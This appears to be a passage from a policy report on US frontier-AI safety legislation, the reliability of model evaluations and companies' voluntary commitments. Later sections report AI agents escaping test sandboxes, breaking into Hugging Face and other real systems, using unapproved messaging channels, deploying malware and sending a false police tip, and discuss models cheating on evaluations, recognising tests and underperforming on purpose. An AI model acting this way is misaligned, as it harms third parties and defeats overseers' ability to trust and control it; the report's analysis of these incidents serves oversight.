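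Lawsuits have problems besides the limit on what a company can pay. The victims would have to prove that a particular model had helped the attacker. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the attacker's prompts. And once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no court can recover every copy.

Lawsuits still work for ordinary harms, so this argument supports strict rules only for a few models and a few dangers. Most proposals in Congress have roughly that scope.

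### What frontier developers have asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules, though neither has asked for a broad power to stop releases. OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let the government block them. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so it would have little force if the centre couldn't keep up with new models. OpenAI also accepted liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, but stated this as a single principle and left the details to others.

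Anthropic's leaked draft bill includes a narrow power to block releases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could use it only when there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that could help make a nerve agent would apparently not be covered, although Lutnick named chemical weapons as one of CAISI's priorities.

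Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models in June under export rules that don't contain the draft's threshold. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

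The developers' requests are good evidence that some form of mandatory testing is workable, since these companies would have to comply with it, but they offer little support for the stricter bills.

### The proposals compared

Cantwell published six principles on 7 October. The bills differ from them and from one another mainly in who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released their draft SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared those two bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judged the SAFE AI Act the stronger.

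Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require that the NSA get full access to a powerful model before release, so the agency can check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

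| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who tests | When | Who can block a release | Penalties and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and outside testers, with independent audits | Continuously | Undecided | Possibly civil or criminal penalties; no bill text |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary | Civil penalties; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
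| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Independent verification organizations | Before release | The government, by refusing approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| American AI Security Act | None described | NSA | Before release | None described | Introduced on 18 September |

A separate bill to create an AI Safety Board would provide for 45 days' access to a model, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's June order.

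Cantwell's plan leaves the most undecided. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties would depend on the violation and that the framework could become more than one bill. But the plan does divide the testing. Government specialists would check whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, because that takes national security expertise. Outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. NIST's standards would also cover open-source models, with closer review for systems that have dangerous abilities or can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls.

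Standards have to specify which safeguards go with which dangers, because a tester can't use a general instruction to be safe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies sort models into hazard levels. The idea comes from biosafety levels, which require stronger containment in laboratories that handle deadlier germs. A model that gave novices real help with a pathogen might then need tighter security for its weights than one that didn't. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is a short time for so many of them to reach agreement.

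The bills also differ on whether government staff should do the testing. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would give the job to independent verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. In its August framework, ARI (2026) took a middle position, in which private verifiers could add to government examinations but only the government could impose binding consequences.

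Government testers don't depend on a developer for their next contract. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test their models faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. But the government would need many more skilled people. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting but says CAISI's budget, which it puts at $15 million, is too small for systematic assessments. Testers who spent years inside one company might also start to see its problems the way its managers do.

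Other members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they went on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Sanders bill goes much further than any of these. It would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

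### Inside the SAFE AI Act

Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would test a model against the government's standards before the company used it internally and again before the company released it. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Some of the models that got out of their developers' test environments this summer were not on sale.

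The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast frontier AI improves by setting "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build even better ones, perhaps faster than people can check them.

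A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI allowed developers to double the computing power used to train their largest model each year, it could check compliance from records of chips and electricity. But if better methods also halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, effective computing power would quadruple each year. A limit on capabilities would account for better methods, but a developer may not know how capable a model is until it has finished training it. CAISI would then have to decide what to do with a model that exceeded the limit.

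Competition is an especially strong argument for a power to order a slowdown, because a company that slows its research alone may fall behind for good, while an extra month of testing only loses it a month of sales. But the power would bind only developers under American law, so the government would need either a comfortable lead over China or an agreement with it to sustain a long slowdown.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a retailer's AI agent broke into a supplier's network while trying to finish an ordinary task, the supplier could sue the developer, even though the two had no contract. An attack that a criminal ordered is harder to call unintended, so the rule seems to fit loss of control better than misuse. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harms they can afford to pay for, and leave the standards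 to deal with larger ones.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's main weakness. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would start on 1 September 2028. CAISI found in July that Z.ai was about six months behind the leading American developers overall. If that gap held, open-weight models could pass today's best American models well before the rules took effect.

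Some delay is unavoidable because the government must write the standards and hire the evaluators. But the secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, so for about a year and a half the government could stop a model before publishing the standard it was meant to meet. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this authority as aimed at a "serious and immediate danger", which should rule out most uses of it. Congress could also introduce the simplest duties, such as reporting incidents, much sooner than the rest.

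### The Senate talks of September 2026

In September, Cruz, the Senate's leading advocate of a light touch, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a release. He was leading the talks together with Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

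On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. But by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and ruled out a committee vote before the election.

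The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, while Cruz told reporters he wanted a role for "independent judges". The senators also hadn't settled how much power the government would have. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of those laws, but the coalition's letter, which arrived during the talks, urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

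Cantwell had no part in the negotiations, although she was the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee. She published her own framework eight days after the report that the talks had stalled. Democrats are about to take control of the Senate and she is in line to chair the committee, so her plan may now matter more than the September draft.

### Approval before release and the power to halt

MONITOR would require approval before release, while the Senate draft would have let developers release models unless the government intervened. Some common objections apply to only one of these designs.

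Third Way compares AI with cars and medicines, which it says the government vets before they reach the public. A drug company does need approval for each new drug, but a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if they don't. The comparison with cars therefore supports binding standards and a power to stop releases, but not licensing.

Requiring approval before release would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and the delay would grow if the agency were short of staff. Suppose the agency can review ten models a year and developers finish twenty. Under a licensing law, the other ten would have to wait, but if the agency could only halt releases, they would go out without a review. The concern about delay therefore applies mostly to licensing, as does the concern that an official certificate would make people trust a model too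 much.

A power to halt has different weaknesses. Officials have to notice the danger in time, and customers may already depend on the model when the order arrives. In June, Fable 5 users lost access for more than two weeks. The company must also be able to carry out the order. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A developer could do this to a model running on its own servers, but not to copies on other people's computers.

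Either power could be misused, and either would need tests good enough to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Appeals are also important for both, because a company that can't challenge a refusal has little protection from a mistaken one.

In at least one case, the government has already exercised something close to approval without a licensing law. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes Altman announcing this as "bad news", and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had then given the model a "green light". Supporters of a statute can reasonably argue that it would replace private requests with published criteria and a right of appeal. But a single case from before the August framework doesn't show that every developer now waits for permission.

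Congress could also combine the two designs. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials object. A similar rule for AI would guarantee officials a chance to review each model, and a slow agency couldn't hold up a release by failing to answer. The American AI Security Act's mandatory review could work this way if Congress added a deadline and a power to block.

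The case for requiring approval is strongest for open-weight models, because regulators cannot recall them after release. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a waiting period and a power to stop releases would prevent many of the same harms with less delay. Requiring approval only for open-weight models would, however, put the heavier burden on open developers, including some that compete with the largest companies.

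## Whether current tests are good enough to write into law

A test used for a licence or a binding safety standard has to produce a correct result for a particular model, usually within weeks, and that result has to survive a challenge from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Researchers mostly need less from their tests, which they use to follow trends and look for weaknesses.

### How testers build an evaluation

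Suppose Congress wants to regulate any model that would let an unskilled criminal shut down a water company's pumps. Testers start from that threat because it defines who the attacker is, what help the attacker already has and what counts as success. Other threats need different tests. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers chemical and biological misuse in one appendix and cyber misuse in another.

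The testers then need tasks that stand in for the threat. They can't have a model attack a real water company, so they might build a copy of its network, leave a flaw in it and hide a line of text that the model can read only by breaking in. A program can check whether the model reports the right text. But the test leaves out parts of a real attack, such as avoiding the company's security staff for two weeks.

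The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Testers turn off the safeguards, give the model hacking tools and let it try repeatedly. The number of tries matters because a model that breaks in on 10 per cent of independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If testers give up too early or choose poor tools, they underestimate what a determined criminal could get from the model.

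A score also needs a human baseline. Testers can time professionals on the same tasks, or see how often amateurs succeed with only a search engine, which is the kind of comparison in NIST's draft guidance on uplift.

Somebody must then choose a threshold, such as breaking into half of the networks that take a professional a full day to breach. Experiments can't determine that number, because it depends on how much risk people will accept. For the government's cyber benchmark, the number is also classified. Finally, somebody must decide what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed roughly this order. It tied capability thresholds to required safeguards and called for a preliminary assessment, then a fuller one, then a decision.

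### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A law that simply requires "safety testing" could mean any of these:

| What is tested | Question | Example | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do at its best, with safeguards off? | Breaking into a copy of a network | Tighter security for models above a threshold |
| Safeguards | How hard is it to get dangerous help from the version on sale? | Trying to jailbreak the model | Resistance to a specified level of attack |
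| Conduct | What does the model do when nobody is attacking it? | Giving an agent a routine task and a chance to exceed its permissions | A limit on how often it breaks its operator's rules |

A good result in one row is weak evidence about the others. A model could refuse every request for help making a weapon and still enter another company's network without permission while doing someone's accounts.

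Tests of safeguards go out of date especially fast because attackers keep inventing new methods. After its experiments on hijacking AI agents, NIST concluded that evaluations must keep adapting even as new systems deal with known attacks. If Congress listed specific attacks in a statute, developers would make sure their systems could block those attacks.

The format of the test also changes the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a paper from March 2026, found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the law set a pass mark of 90 per cent, a model might pass with 95 in one format and fail with 75 in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends that testing mandates cover the range of ways in which people will actually use the model. That is sensible, but legislators would still have to decide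 whether a model must pass in every format or only on average.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails no more than about 1 per cent of the time, but they can't conclude that it never fails.

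If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n* when it is small. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one.

The difference matters once many people use a model. If users made a million dangerous requests a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would let 10,000 through, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would let through ten. Ten might be tolerable for tips on petty fraud but not for instructions that could start an epidemic.

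Computers can send 300,000 prompts fairly cheaply, but someone has to judge the replies. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. An AI grader could do most of the reading, but if it recognized only half of the bad answers, testers would need twice as many trials.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300. Real users have long conversations and upload unusual files that the testers didn't think of. Attackers search for prompts that make the model fail, then share them. The model might then fail nearly every time for anyone who copies one of those prompts, even if its average failure rate on the test set is very low.

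The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests more like real use. Testers take conversations that people had with earlier models, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply, which auditors then check. This catches problems nobody thought to write a test for. It is hardest to do for agents that use tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the state of the websites or files the agent was using. It could also miss dangers that come from abilities only the new model has, since users of older models would have had little reason to ask for things those models couldn't do. Outside testers would usually need the developer's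 help, because the developer has the conversations.

### The trial of 153 novices

Tests on a computer can't show whether an amateur could follow a model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

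Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. To succeed on the main measure, they had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

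Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't show much either way about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the actual rates, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance would have required more than 600 participants.

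The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If a law had banned models that double a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have established whether these models were legal.

The models may have helped a little. About 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the range of uncertainty included no effect.

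Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants used the models clumsily, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A more skilled AI user might have got further, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A law requiring a trial like this before each release would delay the model by months. If the developer could release the model in the meantime, the results might arrive after customers had moved on to its successor.

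### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds on 50% of attempts. The problem for regulators is that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure", according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

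Testers are running out of hard tasks for which they know how long people take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

When a model solves nearly everything in a test suite, its score becomes very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about thirteen months of progress. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Opus 4.6.

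The measure shows how fast models are improving more reliably than it shows any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. The measure would be accurate enough for deciding roughly when Congress should review a law, but is much less suitable for deciding whether a company may sell a particular product.

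Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to show that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In its update, METR also had models design new evaluations, a task that a computer can't mark. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best were still much better than those from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below METR's bar. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't say much about how quickly models are improving at them. This matters for proposals like the SAFE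 AI Act, whose limits on automated AI research would need some way to measure a model's judgement about what to research.

The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that models could complete there. Projections from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may come from the projection, since he wasn't comparing the same tasks. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a model that just met a legal threshold set in benchmark hours could complete work tasks only about a quarter to a third as long.

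### Cheating and test awareness

A model can also get a high score without having the skill the test is meant to measure. NIST defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers set it up. This applies whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the testers wanted, because the score is misleading either way.

CAISI searched its old test logs and found two kinds of cheating. Models sometimes found the answers, for instance by looking up online walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and sometimes tricked the automatic marker. Some models that were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw instead flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the marker counted this as a success. On the benchmark with these tasks, at least 4.8 per cent of logs contained a success achieved by cheating. The lower bounds for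 two public benchmarks were between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent for each kind of cheating CAISI found.

Those rates are mostly small, but other testers have found larger effects. NIST cites Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, which found that performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked access to a website hosting many benchmark answers.

Cheating on a test usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would tend to cause false alarms under a law on dangerous capabilities. It can also make a model that follows the spirit of the rules look worse than one that doesn't. Testers can fix much of this by reading the logs, closing loopholes and agreeing on which tools a model may use. A law could help by requiring developers to keep complete logs.

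Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this is eroding trust in some assessments, and calls AI auditing "still immature". This is a particular problem for tests of conduct, because if a model can tell a test from other situations, its good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by doing badly on a capability test on purpose. The test would then understate what the model can do, which is the error regulators should fear most.

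### Whether weak tests can decide a release

Anthropic has tried using tests this way in its own policy. In 2023 it promised to add stricter safeguards when its models reached certain levels of capability. When it announced a revised policy in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that those levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

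Anthropic had a motive to stress these difficulties, because it was loosening the structure of its policy in the same announcement. But the trial of 153 novices suggests the difficulties are real.

When the evidence is this ambiguous, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Few of the best models could pass if developers had to prove that their models couldn't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but few would fail the same tests if the government had to prove that they could. A bill that says only that a model must "pass an evaluation" therefore leaves out the most important choice, which is who has to prove what.

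Anthropic dealt with its own doubts by adding the safeguards anyway. That is a reasonable use of a weak test when the safeguards are affordable. Relying on a weak test is harder to justify when an unclear result means nobody may use the model, or when a lucky pass lets a developer stop looking for problems.

But the weakness of current tests is also a good argument for putting testing into law, because a legal duty would make developers fund better tests. No company has enough reason to pay for them voluntarily. A developer that ran a 600-person biology trial would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could learn from the results and its own sales might suffer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily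 cost over a million dollars. A million dollars would be a tenth of CAISI's 2026 budget but a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

American drug law is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for writing AI tests into law. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove with well-controlled studies that their products worked, and such studies became routine. Researchers had been running randomized drug trials since the 1940s, so Congress was spreading a method that already worked, whereas an AI testing law would ask developers to help invent one.

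Anthropic's experience supports both sides of this argument. The company says its thresholds pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, so a requirement led to investment. But in more than two years of trying to meet its own requirement, it didn't produce a decisive test. Industry also pays for some research without a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial of novices.

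The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Congress could require developers to pay for tests without requiring their models to pass. It could have someone other than the developer design the tests, and set a pass mark only where separate teams testing the same model regularly get the same result. Requiring models to pass now would reward developers for finding the easiest test that satisfied the law.

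### Which legal duties can work now

A duty to give testers access can work even if today's tests are flawed, because testers with access can try better ones. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

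Voluntary access has limits that a law could remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a government tester with a duty of confidentiality.

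A duty to report results can also work, provided that developers report how they got them. A finding of no failures is less reassuring if it comes from only 300 trials. The report should give the number of attempts, the tools and format, the margin of error, any cheating the testers found and what they couldn't check.

A duty to disclose incidents needs no predictive test, because it covers events that have already happened. Testers can also learn from incident reports what they missed and add it to the next round of tests. But a report, like a prosecution, could come too late to prevent the worst harms.

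Today's tests support pass-or-fail approval less than any other duty, especially for biology and for a model's conduct. If testers find nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or they may have used too few trials or the wrong prompts. A positive result is often much stronger evidence. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a water company's network, and testers confirm from the logs that it didn't cheat, then it is capable of that kind of attack. Current tests can therefore sometimes justify restricting a model for something it has done, particularly in hacking, where demonstrations are fairly cheap and safe, but a failure to make a model do anything dangerous isn't yet enough to certify it as safe.

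## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

As long as tests are too weak to decide most releases, much depends on what developers do voluntarily. The light-touch position relies on them mostly keeping their promises. Companies have been making AI safety promises to the White House since July 2023, so there is now a record to check.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House got fifteen companies to make eight promises in 2023, and Apple joined a year later. The companies said they would red-team their models, share information about dangers, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models could do, study risks to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

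Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

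The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple came last with 13. The worst area was the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the top score was two-thirds. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure is possible with those scores. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 per cent). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with CAISI's predecessor.

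The overall average is a little misleading for frontier models because it includes firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, which are not competing to build the most capable models. Five of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord are in the study, and they averaged 71 per cent. The sixth, xAI, made no promises in 2023. But some points were easy to get. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, at 92 per cent, partly because companies whose models don't generate audio or images got full marks.

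A company scored zero if it hadn't published adequate evidence, even if it had done something to keep the promise. Only one of the eight promises was to publish, and a company has a decent reason to say little about how it guards its weights. The low scores therefore show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their word, not that companies had broken it. That uncertainty is nearly as bad for a policy that relies on public promises instead of enforcement.

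It is also hard to say whether 53 per cent is low, because nobody has scored the same companies on similar compulsory duties. Companies break binding rules too, as MORSECORP's inflated security score shows. The study can't separate what companies did because of the promise from what they would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen described their models' capabilities, which also helps sell them.

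### The Seoul promises and company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

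The largest American developers had all published something by the time of the Paris summit, but the quality and timing varied. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of how the model works and performed in tests, about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google responded that the first release had been experimental.

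Developers have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, when it admitted that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Revising a framework can be reasonable, since a rule written for the models of 2023 could easily be foolish in 2026. But the Seoul promise only matters when keeping it hurts the company, which is also when the company most wants to revise its framework.

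Anthropic has also done more than its policy required. In October 2025, it published a report on the risk that its deployed models would act against the company's intentions (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with a review by METR. The company described the report as practice for when the policy might require one.

The record of purely voluntary compliance mostly ends in 2025, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that has done so since then may just be obeying the law.

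### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had broken in.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved already had a correct answer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

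The harm seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI later said its agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts on four other services.

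OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have and exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI also already had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on this internal test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

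OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public within a day. It then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for a total of six days. In a statement reposted by Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas people had previously believed that only one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

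### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put malicious software online, and it ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site took it down about an hour later. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real, while the oldest carried on despite recognizing this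 too.

The earliest of these incidents was in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic's search also missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth case, from January.

Other incidents happened outside hacking tests. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications. Nineteen dated from August, after Anthropic had announced the first three breaches and begun to tighten its controls.

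| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| A Claude model enters another outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | In a later report |
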